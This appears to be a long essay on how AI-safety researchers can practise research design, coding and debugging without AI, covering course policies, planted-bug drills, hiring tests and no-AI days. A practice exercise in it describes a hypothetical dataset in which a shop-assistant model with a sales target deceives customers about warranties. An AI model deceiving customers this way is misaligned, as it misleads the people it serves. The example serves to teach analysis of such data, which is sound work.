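Scoring predictions gives feedback, often within days, but only on the predictions. Feedback on the quality of a design is slow and noisy. If longer answers cause the gap in the sales experiment, the researcher's prediction comes true, and they log a success for a badly controlled study. The missing control may go unnoticed until a reviewer objects or another team fails to get the same result, and perhaps forever. A researcher can also get an excellent score by running experiments with obvious results.

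Choosing which experiments to do has the same problem. Chris Olah (2021), in *Research Taste Exercises*, points out that testing a research idea often takes months, so a researcher gets only a few pieces of feedback a year. His five exercises try to replace it with feedback that is less reliable but more plentiful:

- Write a list of research ideas, have a respected mentor rate each from 1 to 10, and discuss the disagreements.
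- Watch for other people trying ideas one has had, and compare the results with one's expectations.
- Interview other researchers about how they choose problems.
- Read the history of science and ask why some people pursued important directions that their contemporaries ignored.
- Ask where one's own taste, and that of one's research community, has been wrong in the past few years.

Olah, who calls the post a rough note and himself "hardly an expert", thinks exercises like these have helped him and occasionally people he has mentored. The first exercise is the easiest to schedule, but it measures agreement with the mentor. Christian Szegedy, whose reply Olah reprints, said that most of his errors came from listening to respected mentors' criticism. Olah sees much truth in this but warns of survivorship bias, since people whose mentors were right to discourage them are less likely to tell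 the story. Preetum Nakkiran, in another reply, recommends writing a few pages, including the expected findings, before committing a month or more to a project, and getting feedback on them. This resembles the design page on a larger scale.

A written record at least makes slow feedback possible. In *My research logfile*, Carlini published his old notes of research ideas, stopping at 2019 so that he could judge them with hindsight. He had pursued only about one in five of the ideas he thought worth writing down, so his own experiments gave him no evidence about the rest. A team could reread its design pages after a year and mark which controls mattered and which rival explanations nobody had listed. Someone who fills in one page a month would have about a dozen cases to learn from.

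## How can researchers practise writing and debugging experiment code unaided?

A well-designed experiment can still fail if the code runs something slightly different from what was planned. Researchers can practise coding by filling in blank functions and running ready-made tests on them, writing a small component from scratch, or looking for bugs that a colleague has planted in working code.

### Filling in blank functions

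ARENA (the Alignment Research Engineer Accelerator), a training programme for people moving into technical AI safety, teaches mainly by having participants fill in blank functions. An exercise gives the function's name, its inputs and a description of what it should return. The participant writes the body and runs a test, which shows within seconds whether the output is right. In one chapter, participants build a transformer, the type of neural network behind most language models, and load the published weights of OpenAI's GPT-2 into it. If they have built it correctly, its outputs closely match GPT-2's.

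McDougall and O'Rourke (2023), in *ARENA 2.0*, report on a six-week run that gave participants at least 240 hours of study, with teaching assistants and pair programming. All 16 people who answered one exit question agreed that they had gained practical skills for the job they wanted. Participants rated the structure of the transformers chapter 9 out of 10, but that of the chapter on training at scale only 5. People who had hoped to learn about large-scale training or RLHF wanted to build more from first principles, because the exercises relied on libraries that hid the details. The organisers had also tested those chapters on fewer people beforehand, so the libraries may not fully explain the low rating. McDougall and O'Rourke wanted better measures than self-report for later runs, which makes sense given that the Turkish students misjudged their own learning.

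*ARENA in 12 weeks*, an unofficial version, spreads the exercises over weekly sessions of three to four hours in groups of two or three. A group that gets stuck may read the solution but then has to work it out again, so it gets a worked example followed by retrieval practice. This suits newcomers, but because the exercises provide blank functions to fill in, they don't give practice in two parts of a researcher's job: dividing a problem into functions and deciding what to test.

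### Starting from an empty file

In Stanford's CS336, students build a language model from scratch. *CS336 Assignment 1 (basics)* (2026) gives them an empty folder for their code. They write the tokenizer, the model, the optimiser and the training loop, and may not use PyTorch's ready-made layers. Tests call their code through a small connecting file, so students can organise it however they like.

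The finished program also has to meet a numerical target on TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories. Training a correct and efficient version takes 20 to 30 minutes on one B200 graphics card and costs less than $4 at the rental prices Stanford CS336 lists. A recent laptop can do a shorter run with an easier target.

Students had about two weeks for the assignment in spring 2026, more than most working researchers could spare. A researcher can write one component, such as an attention layer or the scoring code for an evaluation, in an afternoon. Someone practising alone also has to write the tests, preferably before the code. Deciding what would prove a component wrong is a skill they also need for checking an agent's work.

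### A causal mask and a loss that is too low

A language model learns by predicting the next token at every position in a text. In the attention step, each position gathers information from others. Attention computes a score for every pair of positions, uses a function called softmax to turn the scores into weights that add up to one, and outputs a weighted average.

During training the whole text is present, so the position that has to predict "sat" could look at "sat". A causal mask prevents this by setting the scores for later positions to minus infinity, which softmax turns into weights of zero.

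The mask takes one line of PyTorch, and there are two common ways to write it. Thomas (2025), in *Writing an LLM from scratch, part 9*, goes through both. One uses `torch.tril` to keep the lower triangle of a table of ones, which marks what each position may see. The other uses `torch.triu` with `diagonal=1` to mark what it may not see. An easy mistake is to carry `diagonal=1` over into the first version:

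```
torch.tril(ones)               torch.tril(ones, diagonal=1)

       The cat sat down               The cat sat down
The     1   0   0   0          The     1   1   0   0
cat     1   1   0   0          cat     1   1   1   0
sat     1   1   1   0          sat     1   1   1   1
down    1   1   1   1          down    1   1   1   1
```

Each row shows which words one token can attend to. In the table on the right, "The" can attend to "cat", the word it has to predict, yet the program runs normally. The opposite mistake, leaving `diagonal=1` out of the `triu` version, blocks every position in the first row, so softmax returns "not a number" and the person notices almost at once.

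The silent version shows up in the loss, the average of −log *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave the correct next token. With a vocabulary of 10,000 tokens, an untrained model starts near log 10,000, or 9.2. The CS336 target is 1.45 or lower, which means a typical *p* of about 23%. With the leaky mask, the model can learn to copy the next token, and the loss might fall to 0.05, a typical *p* of 95%. A model that can't see the next token couldn't reach that loss on unfamiliar stories, because dozens of names fit after "a little girl named".

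Several routine checks miss this bug because they look for a loss that is too high:

- The loss on held-out stories is just as low, because the leak is in the model and not in the data.
- Stanford CS336 recommends first checking that the model can memorise one small batch. A leaky model passes easily.
- A target of "at most 1.45" has no lower limit, so a leaky model meets it.

A researcher who writes down a plausible range for the loss before the run, say 1.3 to 2, will stop to investigate a loss of 0.05. Generating text also exposes the problem, because the model no longer has the next token to copy and its stories come out as nonsense.

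The most direct check is a perturbation test, which the course notes Lynx Cortex describe as more convincing than reading the code. The researcher runs the model on "The cat sat down", changes the last word to "up", and runs it again. With a correct mask, the outputs for the first three words stay the same, but with the leaky mask, the output for "sat" changes. Each extra layer lets the leak reach one position further back.

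An experienced researcher who writes the mask correctly the first time can still use the exercise by deliberately shifting the diagonal and predicting the loss before running the code.

### Running a planted-bug drill

Writing a mask by hand is a good way to learn about one bug. In a planted-bug drill, the practitioner doesn't know which bug to look for, so the drill is closer to reviewing an agent's code. The case for the drill is indirect. The AI and no-AI groups in Shen and Tamkin's trial differed most in debugging, and practice should resemble the work people want to get better at.

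Karpathy's *A Recipe for Training Neural Networks* lists bugs that are good for practice because, as he points out, a misconfigured network will usually still train and just work a bit worse. The first four rows below come from his list, and the last is the leak from the truth-probe example.

| Planted bug | Likely symptom | A check that exposes it |
|---|---|---|
| An off-by-one error lets the model read its own target | The loss is implausibly low | Change the last token and compare earlier outputs |
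| The code clips the loss instead of the gradients | Training ignores the most unusual examples | Feed in one example with a huge loss and see whether its gradient is zero |
| The code mirrors images but not their left/right labels | Accuracy stays surprisingly good | Look at a dozen training images next to their labels |
| The code loads pretrained weights but centres the data with a different mean | Results are slightly worse | Compare the mean with the one used for the original training |
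| Some test statements are also in a probe's training set | Accuracy is implausibly high | Search for statements that appear in both sets |

A one-hour drill could run like this:

1. The setter takes a working script of 200 to 300 lines with a known result and plants five bugs, none of which crashes it.
2. The setter runs the script with each bug separately, confirms that the result or a check changes, and records the line and the effect.
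3. The practitioner gets the script and a paragraph on what it should do. They may run and edit the code, but they can't use AI or look at the file's history.
4. For every suspected bug, the practitioner names the line and gives a test or an argument showing that it is wrong.
5. The two of them go through the list the same day, including the bugs that the practitioner missed.

The bugs will be more realistic if the setter reintroduces ones the team has already fixed. An AI could also plant them, because the setter isn't the one practising. A few scripts should contain no planted bugs, because researchers at work aren't told whether there is a bug to find, and someone who always expects five will keep looking until they have five.

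### Scoring the drill

Suppose two researchers search the same script, which has five planted bugs:

| | Researcher A | Researcher B |
|---|---|---|
| Problems reported | 7 | 3 |
| Planted bugs found | 4 of 5 | 3 of 5 |
| False alarms | 3 | 0 |
| Time | 55 minutes | 35 minutes |

If investigating a false alarm takes ten minutes, researcher A's report takes 50 minutes more than researcher B's, because the false alarms add 30 minutes and the longer search adds 20. Finding the extra bug justifies that time if the bug would have delayed the project by more than 50 minutes. A leaky mask would invalidate the whole experiment, whereas a wrong chart label might take two minutes to fix. The setter should therefore rank the bugs by their consequences before the drill, and report the three numbers separately rather than as one score. A real bug that the setter didn't plant counts as a find.

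A single drill is a poor measure of skill. Someone who finds 60% of such bugs on average will, by chance, find two or fewer in about a third of drills and four or more in another third. To show an improvement from 60% to 80%, a person would need about 12 drills before and 12 after, with bugs of similar difficulty. For one person, the scores are mainly useful for the debrief, where missing data leaks three times in a row, for example, would show what to practise next.

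### How much AI should the rules allow?

All of these exercises can allow some AI, and the rules form a ladder:

| Rule | What the AI may do | What the person still has to do |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | Nothing | Everything, including finding the right documentation and thinking of what to check |
| Tutor-only use | Explain concepts and error messages, give hints | Notice the problem, write all the code, run the checks |
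| Line completion | Finish the line that the person is typing | Choose the structure, and judge each suggestion before accepting it |
| Agents | Write, run and repair the code | State the goal precisely, review the result, answer for it |

Courses disagree most about AI line completion. Northeastern University's *Policy on use of AI* (2025), for a software engineering course, allowed it because it saves typing "without much impact on your learning experience". By May 2026, the university's *Policy on use of AI* (2026) had banned all AI tools, including line completion, from individual work. The CS336 course page strongly encourages students to switch AI completion off, and its assignment adds that earlier students found it easier to engage with the material that way. Students can still use ordinary completion of function names.

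The causal mask exercise supports the stricter courses' approach, because the solution is one line that a completion tool will probably write as soon as the person types `mask =`. Line completion ranks as a small amount of help, but in a short exercise it can give away more than a conversation with a tutor. For this reason, Warner tells people to switch off line completion in *transformer-from-scratch*, a set of similar exercises, and supplies a prompt for each exercise that asks a chatbot to guide them without giving the solution.

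Researchers who use AI only as a tutor need a rule they can apply while they work. CS51's *Generative AI policy* suggests that good questions usually start with "why", while "how" questions and commands tend to hand the work to the AI. Another programming course, MPCS 51042, forbids students from pasting in code but lets them paste an error message and ask how to diagnose it. That works for crashes, but a leaky mask produces no error message, so the researcher has to notice the 0.05 before they can ask about it.

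Students in Stanford's CS336 must give any AI agent they use a file of rules, *AI Agent Guidelines for CS336 at Stanford* (2026). Under these rules, the agent should act as a teaching assistant, asking what the student has tried and suggesting small tests. It must not write Python or pseudocode, edit the student's files, run commands, or point to other people's implementations.

In one sample exchange, a student's causal mask seems wrong and training diverges. The agent suggests checking that the mask is applied before softmax, that its shape matches the scores, and that blocked positions get a very negative number instead of zero. It then suggests printing the scores for a three-token sequence. The three checks would miss a shifted diagonal, but the printout would reveal it. Another sample, at least in a copy reposted in June 2026, is a poor example, because the student asks how to speed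 up a slow tokenizer and the agent replies about communication between graphics cards. The University of San Francisco's *Claude Code Resources* (2026) offer a similar file for Claude Code. Anyone can delete such a file, so it helps only people who want the restriction.

The staff of a Northeastern University course on building systems with language models want students to learn to code both with and without AI. According to the course's *Policies*, they mark the parts of each assignment where a language model may help, and students turn their assistants off for the rest. A researcher could mark up a real experiment in the same way, without needing a separate practice session, by giving the plotting and file handling to an agent and writing the mask and the scoring rule by hand.

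Courses that allow agents usually hold students responsible for the resulting code. Northeastern University's *Group project AI policy* says that students who keep saying they don't know why the code is there because the AI produced it will fail. The *AI and LLM Usage Policy* of TARDIS, an open-source research project, says contributors may be disqualified if they can't explain AI-generated code. DataTalks.Club's *AI Usage Policy* asks people to understand what they submit but includes no check. Explaining a line to a colleague takes a few minutes and tests whether someone understands it, but not whether they could have written it.

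### Is tutor-only use enough?

ARENA's self-study page lets people work through the material however they like. Nanda is stricter about the same exercises, telling learners to use only a browser-based AI, only as a tutor, and not to copy and paste its code. A browser chat can't edit the learner's files, which discourages them from delegating the coding.

For research code, he gives nearly the opposite advice, which is to use AI heavily. He credits better models with a good part of the rapid improvement he saw in the people he mentors through MATS, a research training programme. He reconciles the two pieces of advice by asking whether the tool is new to the person. He thinks someone learning an unfamiliar library should try to write the code first and turn to the AI when stuck. That is sensible for newcomers, but it leaves open whether experienced researchers should keep practising with libraries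 they already know.

The evidence that practising with no AI works better than using it only as a tutor is weak. In the trials with Trio and with Turkish students, people who got only explanations or hints did about as well as the no-AI groups, though neither trial involved researchers. A tutor can also save someone from losing an hour to a typo. For newcomers writing code, tutor-only use looks like the better default.

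Debugging is different, because a tutor's hints are mostly a list of things to check. In the CS336 exchange, the student only has to run the checks, but someone reviewing an agent's experiment needs to be able to come up with them. The reviewer could ask another AI for the list, and often should, but would first have to suspect that something was wrong. That is a good reason to keep AI out of planted-bug drills at least until the debrief, when comparing the practitioner's list with an AI's would show what each missed.

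### Coding agents that teach

All these rules depend on people being willing to restrict their tools. Mehra and colleagues, who built the SHIELD prototype, would rather let the agent write the code and add the teaching afterwards. They worry about "knowledge debt", the accumulated changes that an agent has made and the developer doesn't understand, which become a problem only when the developer has to repair something alone.

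They propose that any such system should be unobtrusive, intervene at suitable times and adjust to what the developer already knows. In their example, a developer asks an agent to fix a program that resends failed payment messages at fixed intervals. The agent makes the waits longer and slightly random, and SHIELD's question is about the idea behind that change.

SHIELD chooses its questions using a map of the concepts the developer has shown they know. It can start the map from code the developer wrote, assuming they understood it. Someone who has delegated their coding for a year may have written little code recently, and their older code is a poor guide to what they know now if skills fade.

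The bigger problem for experiment code is that SHIELD relies on the agent's own account of its changes. An agent can report that it deliberately chose one kind of mask over another, which gives the researcher a useful question about masks. But if it shifted the diagonal by accident, it has no choice to report, so the researcher may get a good lesson on causal masking while the leak stays in the code. Mehra and colleagues report promising reactions to demonstrations inside their company, Accenture, and plan a user study. That study could include planted bugs to test whether answering SHIELD's questions makes developers any better at finding them.

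## What do unassisted interviews and work trials measure?

Candidates for alignment jobs do many of the same exercises as people who practise without AI, but in hiring the exercises are meant to measure skill rather than improve it. Employers therefore need tasks that separate strong candidates from weak ones, and they disagree about whether AI use spoils the comparison.

### Four kinds of hiring task

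- **Live coding.** The candidate writes code while an interviewer watches. Generally Intelligent's *Our technical hiring process* (2023) describes a typical version at an AI company. Candidates used their own editor, looked up whatever they liked and could paste code they understood, but they could not use coding assistants.
- **Take-home tasks.** The candidate works alone against a time limit. The task in Apollo Research's *We’re hiring* takes 2 to 2.5 hours and resembles the job, which at Apollo means testing AI models for deception and similar behaviour.
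- **Research questions.** The candidate designs an experiment or criticises one. An interviewer might describe a probe with 97% accuracy and ask what else could explain the figure. The UK AI Security Institute's *Research Engineer/Research Scientist* advert, which closed in June 2026, includes a research interview and asks research scientists to be able to "poke holes in safety claims".
- **Paid work trials.** The candidate joins the team for a while. METR's *Careers* describes a trial of about two days in person. METR, which measures what AI systems can do autonomously, pays for its trials and take-home tests. An older posting on the Alignment Research Center's job board, *General Expression of Interest*, proposed one to four weeks.

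Research programmes select people in similar ways. Neel Nanda asked applicants to the 2025 round of his MATS stream to spend 12 to 20 hours on an interpretability problem of their choice and write up what they learned (*Neel Nanda MATS Applications Open (Due Aug 29)*). This task covers far more of a researcher's job than an hour of live coding, because applicants have to choose a question, run the experiments and judge the evidence.

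### Who forbids AI, and why

The rules below come from Anthropic's *How to collaborate with Claude during our hiring process* (2025), Nanda's call for applicants, Elicit's *Coding Assistants in Technical Interviews* and MATS's *Frequently asked questions*.

| Who sets the rule | Stage | Rule on AI |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Take-home tasks and live interviews | None unless the company says otherwise |
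| MATS | Application | No language models unless a form or work test permits them |
| Elicit | Technical interviews | Encouraged, as long as the candidate understands the code |
| Nanda | 12 to 20 hour research task | Strongly recommended |

Anthropic wants to see how candidates think through problems in real time. It doesn't object to AI in general, and it encourages candidates to use Claude to prepare for interviews.

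Elicit, which makes an AI research assistant, gives two reasons for letting candidates use coding assistants. Its engineers use these tools all the time, so a ban would mislead candidates about the job and disrupt their work. Using an assistant well is also a skill, and some candidates have shown they lack it by accepting large blocks of code with an obvious bug.

Elicit became more cautious about AI use in interviews after a candidate pasted a whole file into the Cursor editor and asked what was wrong with it. The model found the bug that was holding the candidate back, so the interviewer learned little about what the candidate could do. Elicit did not mark the candidate down. If a candidate now starts relying on an assistant to do the thinking, the interviewer asks them to explain the code, describe the trade-offs and propose alternatives. This only works if an interviewer is present, so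 a take-home task would need a conversation afterwards.

Nanda wants to know how well applicants will do as researchers with the tools they would really use. He holds them responsible for the quality of their code and writing, and rejects write-ups that read like careless AI text.

Several organisations publish the stages of their hiring process without saying whether candidates may use AI in the tests. The careers pages of METR and Apollo Research have no rule on this, although Apollo looks for people who make "fluent, daily use of AI tools and coding agents". Redwood Research's *Careers* lists experience with machine learning and software engineering as requirements for technical staff, but doesn't mention AI use. Government Digital and Data's *Prepare for your interview*, the UK government's guidance for digital jobs, strictly prohibits AI in interviews and live assessments. The AI Security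 Institute is a government body, but its advert refers candidates to separate guidance, so it is unclear whether the ban covers its technical assessment. Candidates should ask whether they may use AI before they start.

### A take-home test that Anthropic's models beat

Allowing AI in a test works only while people can add something to what the AI does alone. Anthropic's performance engineers, who make its models run faster on specialised chips, learned this from their own take-home test. Hume describes writing and rewriting the test in *Designing AI-resistant technical evaluations* (January 2026).

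In one Anthropic take-home test, candidates received a program for a simulated chip and had to make it run in as few clock cycles as possible. Unlike most of the company's take-homes, this one allowed AI, because Anthropic's engineers use AI at work. More than 1,000 people have taken the test since early 2024, and dozens of them now work there.

| Version | Time limit | What Claude did |
|---|---|---|
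| Original | 4 hours | Opus 4 beat almost all human candidates |
| Second, starting where Opus 4 had struggled | 2 hours | Opus 4.5 passed in under an hour and matched the best human score by the end |
| A harder problem about moving data around the chip | Never used | Opus 4.5 solved it when it had longer to think |
| Puzzles with a tiny, unusual set of instructions | In use in January 2026 | Opus 4.5 failed |

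The best human score on the second version came from someone who had used an earlier Claude heavily. Once Opus 4.5 could match that score alone, a candidate's best strategy was to give it the whole task, so the score would have measured the model's ability instead of the candidate's.

Hume rejected a ban on AI because it would have been hard to enforce, and because he thought people who are still useful at work should be able to show it with the tools they have there. Colleagues suggested passing only candidates who did much better than Claude alone. But candidates spend about half of the two hours reading the problem, and Hume expected them to fall behind the model and work out only afterwards what it had done.

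Hume chose puzzles unlike anything in the model's training data. Candidates get no debugging tools, and part of the test is deciding whether to build some, by hand or with an AI. Early scores matched the quality of candidates' past work. He regrets that the puzzles look less like the job and concludes that "realism may be a luxury we no longer have". He tested them on Opus 4.5, which newer models have since overtaken, and he didn't expect them to last indefinitely.

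Anthropic has published the original test without a time limit. An ordinary session with Opus 4.5 reached 1,790 cycles, about what the best human achieved in two hours. Many hours in an improved setup brought this down to 1,363, but the best human solution with unlimited time was still substantially faster. Much of what such a test measures therefore depends on the time limit. The model's speed counts for a lot in two hours, but with unlimited time the best engineers' ideas still counted for more, at least in January 2026.

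### How well do such tests predict performance?

Hume says that the original test "proved predictive". His main example is an early hire who scored far above everyone else and soon found a way around a compiler bug that was blocking a launch. Several of the team's best engineers also came straight from university after doing well on the test. These cases are encouraging, but the company never saw how the people it rejected would have performed.

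Personnel psychologists judge a selection method by the correlation between candidates' scores and their later job performance, usually as rated by a supervisor. Employers hire mostly high scorers, so the scores of the people hired cover a narrower range than those of all applicants. This makes the correlation weaker than it would be among all applicants, so researchers adjust it upwards.

In a work sample test, the candidate does a piece of the job. In a structured interview, every candidate gets the same questions and the interviewers score the answers on a fixed scale. Schmidt and Hunter's 1998 review gave high adjusted figures for how well such methods predict job performance. In 2022, Sackett, Zhang and colleagues argued that many of the adjustments had been too large and published lower figures.

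| Method | Correlation, 1998 | Correlation, 2022 | Chance that someone in the top half on the test is in the top half at work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Structured interview | 0.51 | 0.42 | 64% |
| Work sample | 0.54 | 0.33 | 61% |
| Unstructured interview | 0.38 | 0.19 | 56% |

The last column is calculated from the 2022 figures, assuming that scores and performance both follow a bell curve. A coin toss would give 50%. Work samples are useful but far from decisive, and an informal chat about research is barely better than chance. An alignment team could improve its research interviews with little effort by asking everyone about the same flawed experiment and agreeing beforehand what a good answer contains.

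These are averages over many occupations, few of them like research, and nearly all the underlying studies predate AI assistants. They don't show whether a work sample done without AI predicts performance in a job done with it.

### Ten thousand competitive programmers

Other evidence compares how people practise with how they perform when AI is unavailable. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (Yao, 2026) followed 10,419 users of Codeforces, a website for programming practice and contests, from 2018 to 2025. Users practise there unsupervised, so they can use as much AI as they like. Some also got through qualifying rounds to the finals of the International Collegiate Programming Contest (ICPC) or a similar olympiad for school students. In the ICPC finals, teams of three students solve problems in person without their own devices or outside help.

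Yao could not see who used AI and instead inferred it from three patterns that together form an "AI-prompt signature": solving more problems on the first attempt, making fewer attempts per solved problem, and making fewer quick retries after a failure. People who submit AI-written code should show all three, partly because they find it hard to fix code they did not write.

Among users with no link to either contest, a signature one standard deviation stronger went with a gain about 18 points smaller on the site's rating scale, where the average gain was 300. Among users who had reached the contests, there was no clear association. The pattern was reversed among ICPC contestants who had started competing after the coding assistant GitHub Copilot came out in 2021. Those whose practice had shifted more towards the signature before the contest were on teams that scored higher without AI.

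Selection could produce this pattern even if AI affects people differently. Imagine 100 programmers who use little AI and all score 50 on an unassisted test. Another 100 use it heavily. Thirty of them work hard at the problems, using AI as a tutor, and score 70, while the rest let AI do the work and score 30. A contest that admits anyone who scores at least 45 would take all the light users but only the 30 heavy users who scored 70.

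| | Average score, everyone | Average score, those admitted |
|---|---|---|
| Light AI users | 50 | 50 |
| Heavy AI users | 42 | 70 |

Heavy AI use is associated with lower scores in the whole group but higher scores among those admitted. This is because the contest removed the people who had delegated to AI, not because it changed anyone's skill.

Some experimental evidence supports the idea that AI widens the differences between people in this way. Yao describes a three-month trial by Autor and others with patent lawyers. On a later task without AI, junior lawyers who had worked with it did no better on average than those who had not, but their scores were more often either good or poor.

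If a research lab hired its staff through unassisted tests, they all belong in the right-hand column of the table. The lab might find that its heaviest AI users are its best researchers and wrongly conclude that heavy use is good for everyone, including newcomers who have not passed such a test.

The Codeforces result is fragile. It is based on 67 contestants from the AI era, and each score belongs to a team of three. Their association alone falls just short of significance (p = 0.055), although it differs significantly from that of contestants who started before AI (p = 0.028). The difference is about 0.16 more problems solved, on an average of 4.8, for a shift one standard deviation larger. When Yao included people who had practised less, the difference shrank and was no longer significant. The school olympiad result was in the same direction but could easily be due to chance (p = 0.31).

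The signature might not measure AI use either. People who joined the site before Copilot had the same habits at the same career stage as people who joined afterwards. The gap in first-attempt successes between the newest and oldest users was also largest on hard problems, where AI should have helped least. Yao accepts that a gradual change in how people practise could explain these findings as well as AI use does.

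The study therefore gives modest support to using supervised tests without AI to distinguish candidates who wrote their code from those who delegated it, since a portfolio of working code looks the same in either case. According to Yao, experiments by Cowgill and others found that applicants' access to ChatGPT made employers and investors 4 to 9% less accurate at judging them. But these tests only reveal skill that candidates already have, and the study gives no reason to think that taking them improves it.

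### When the job itself uses AI

Work samples are supposed to resemble the work. In its job advert, the AI Security Institute requires candidates to build and supervise AI agents while checking the quality of their output, and requires research scientists to be able to write experiment code. A test without AI covers only part of this work. It shows whether someone could catch an agent's mistake without help, but reveals very little about how well they would direct the agent.

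A test with AI has the opposite weakness, because it can hide differences in skill. In the patent trial, junior lawyers drafted as well as senior ones while they had AI, and the difference appeared only when the AI was gone. How much that difference matters depends on how often the AI makes mistakes that only a skilled person would notice. Hume says his team's remaining work is mostly hard debugging, system design and checking that systems are correct, all of which are difficult to test objectively in a short time.

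Banning AI in every round can exclude good candidates. In Anthropic's Claude Code sessions, understanding the problem mattered far more than a software background. An unassisted coding test would turn away someone who designs excellent experiments and has agents write the code, but an unassisted research interview would not. If an employer has room for only one round without AI, the research interview is probably the better choice, combined with a take-home task that allows AI and a conversation about the result. For jobs that consist mainly of checking agents' work, the unassisted round could be a planted-bug drill.

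Larger companies can use both kinds of test. The Decoder's *Anthropic bans AI tools during job interviews* cites a Bloomberg Businessweek report that Anthropic's candidates go through up to five rounds. A small research group could hardly ask candidates for that much time.

### Do hiring tasks train anyone?

Preparing for a hiring task can be good practice if the task resembles the work. Apollo Research has said that it sets no general coding puzzles. One of its adverts, *Evals Research Scientist / Engineer*, suggests that candidates prepare by building evaluations of AI agents in Inspect, an open-source tool for testing models. The job involves the same work, so this preparation is useful practice even for candidates who don't get an offer. Someone who spends a month on general algorithm puzzles will get better at them, but it is doubtful that the skill transfers to writing experiment code.

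Nanda designed his application to be worth candidates' time whatever the outcome. He says they often learn a lot and are surprised by how much they get done. This is his impression of people who could use AI freely, so it is weak evidence about unassisted practice.

The tasks make poor practice, mainly because candidates get little feedback. Many learn only whether they passed, and may not hear about a silent bug in their code. Candidates also do each task only once, with no follow-up a few weeks later to practise the skill again.

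Hiring tests without AI might help more by giving people a reason to practise without it beforehand. Yao considers this explanation for the Codeforces pattern but cannot separate it from the possibility that some people practise without AI anyway. If expecting a test does lead people to practise this way, the effect probably depends on the stakes. ICPC medals help people get jobs, whereas a test that nobody else sees gives little reason to prepare.

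### A yearly retake

Staff could still use a hiring task as a private check on their own skills. Performance engineers could take Anthropic's published test, which produces an objective score, although they would remember the tricks if they took it again. Alignment researchers need a task closer to their work, with new material each year.

One version reuses the sales-target question from the paper design exercise. A colleague, the setter, prepares a file of 1,200 answers, half from a model with a sales target. Each row gives the customer's question, the shop-assistant model's answer and a grader's verdict on whether it is deceptive. The setter also plants a trap and writes an answer sheet, with an AI's help if that saves time.

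The researcher has 90 minutes to decide what the data show, starting from an empty file. They may use documentation and search, but no generative AI, so they switch off line completion and ignore any AI summaries in the search results. They then spend 30 minutes marking their own work.

| Part | Points | What earns full marks |
|---|---|---|
| Plan, in the first 15 minutes, before opening the file | 5 | Names the comparison, the unit to count and a result that would count against the hypothesis |
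| Code | 5 | Gets the right rates for both groups and for each question |
| Trap | 6 | Finds it and shows how it changes the result |
| Conclusion | 4 | Claims no more than the data support |

In this year's file, 10% of the model's answers are deceptive without the sales target and 15% with it. The 600 answers in each group come from only 30 questions, asked 20 times each. Two questions about extended warranties account for the whole gap, with 5 deceptive answers out of 40 without the target and 35 out of 40 with it. The other 28 questions show no change. The 95% confidence interval for the gap is 1.3 to 8.7 points if the researcher treats all the answers as independent, but about −2 to 12 points, which includes zero, if the researcher counts questions instead. The data suggest that a sales target makes the model deceive customers about warranties, but they don't support a claim about customers'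 questions in general.

The next file could contain a grader that flags long answers, or rows that appear twice. The setter should keep the difficulty similar, but this is hard to judge, so scores will vary for reasons unrelated to skill. In the first year, the researcher can take two versions two weeks apart to see how much their scores vary. If they score 13 and 16, a 12 the next year means little, while a 6 is a reason to start practising the part where they lost the points.

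Only the researcher sees the score. The setter hands over the answer sheet without seeing the attempt, and managers don't know who took part. If scores affected pay or promotion, people would have a reason to break the rule against using AI, and the scores would be useless even to the researchers themselves. Because scores are private, the organisation learns nothing about its staff as a whole.

Judging by the research on spacing, two hours a year is too little to maintain a skill, so the retake mainly shows whether someone needs regular practice. Afterwards, the researcher can give the same file and question to an AI agent. If only the agent finds the trap, the researcher's own checks need work and an agent's review would have helped. If both miss it, the trap belongs on the list of things the researcher checks by hand.

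## What happens when a whole team works a day without AI?

A manual day can show how much a team's daily work depends on AI, because the whole team finds out what becomes slow or impossible without it. A private retake only shows one person what they can still do. Few organisations have described holding a manual day, and the most detailed account comes from Atlassian, which makes workplace software.

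### Atlassian's Play Day and Pause Day

Atlassian's *AI Play/Pause Days* gives instructions for teams of 3 to 15 people to work one day with as much AI as possible and the next day with none.

1. A facilitator picks two consecutive working days and sets up a shared document, which takes about 20 minutes. Everyone keeps their usual tasks and meetings.
2. On Play Day, people use AI for as much of their work as company policy allows, including tasks they would normally do without it. They note where it worked well and where it didn't.
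3. On Pause Day, they do similar work without chat assistants, AI writing features or AI-generated search results. They may keep features that they can't practically switch off, and may use AI if essential work would otherwise stop. They write down any slips, when they missed AI most, and whether anything felt better without it.
4. At the next team meeting, they spend ten minutes discussing the notes and sort their observations into "AI clearly helps", "Still a toss-up" and "Better without AI".
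5. In the last five minutes, they agree on one to three practices to keep, and each person names one thing they will do differently.

Atlassian's research group, the Teamwork Lab, tried a day without AI with about 120 people, who were the company's talent acquisition specialists according to Allwork.Space's *Workers Fear AI's Impact On Society* (2026). The results therefore come from recruiters, not developers or researchers. On Pause Day, when participants worked without AI, 82% felt the urge to use it, and almost a quarter turned to it out of habit. They also found their tasks harder to finish. On Play Day, when they used AI, priority work felt 44% easier and stress was 22% lower, but nearly half of the written reflections mentioned the effort of checking and correcting the AI's output.

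Afterwards, 92% said they were more confident about when not to use AI, and 89% said their team had a clearer shared understanding of when to use it. Atlassian credits the team discussion for the shared understanding. That is plausible, but Atlassian mentions no comparison group that held the discussion without the two days, so the discussion alone might have had the same effect.

The comparison between the days has two weaknesses. It compares maximum AI use with none, so the 44% doesn't measure what people would lose by giving up their normal amount of AI. Play Day also came first. Liu and colleagues found that people do worse just after losing access to AI, so a day of heavy use might make the next day feel harder. Half the teams could have started with Pause Day to test this.

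The experiment doesn't appear to have tested skill, and people can feel confident about when to avoid AI and still be wrong. The results are better evidence about habits than about skill. Allwork.Space reports that in a wider Atlassian survey of knowledge workers, 57% believed they could perform just as well without AI and only 19% expected difficulty. A day without AI is a quick way to check that belief.

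### No AI Fridays

*No AI Fridays*, a campaign page from 2026, argues that software teams should turn off their AI assistants for one day a week. Its author, who uses the name lazilyevaluated, claims to have mandated the practice "as the CEO of HTMX". The free web-development library htmx exists, but the CEO title may be a joke.

At least one day a week, people write code by hand, read the documentation and think problems through themselves, without taking even "a peek or two" at AI. AI code reviewers such as Greptile are allowed, because a person can learn from their comments on handwritten code. This makes the day closer to using AI only as a tutor than to working fully unassisted. But someone whose job is checking an agent's experiments would be leaving the AI to do the reviewing, which is what they most need to practise.

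lazilyevaluated gives several reasons for the day:

- Studies link AI use to weaker critical thinking, less engagement with work and poorer skill formation. One of them is Shen and Tamkin's trial, which says nothing about whether one day a week without AI makes up for the other four.
- Developers who delegate decisions stop noticing the trade-offs. A day without AI lets them look back at the choices it made for them.
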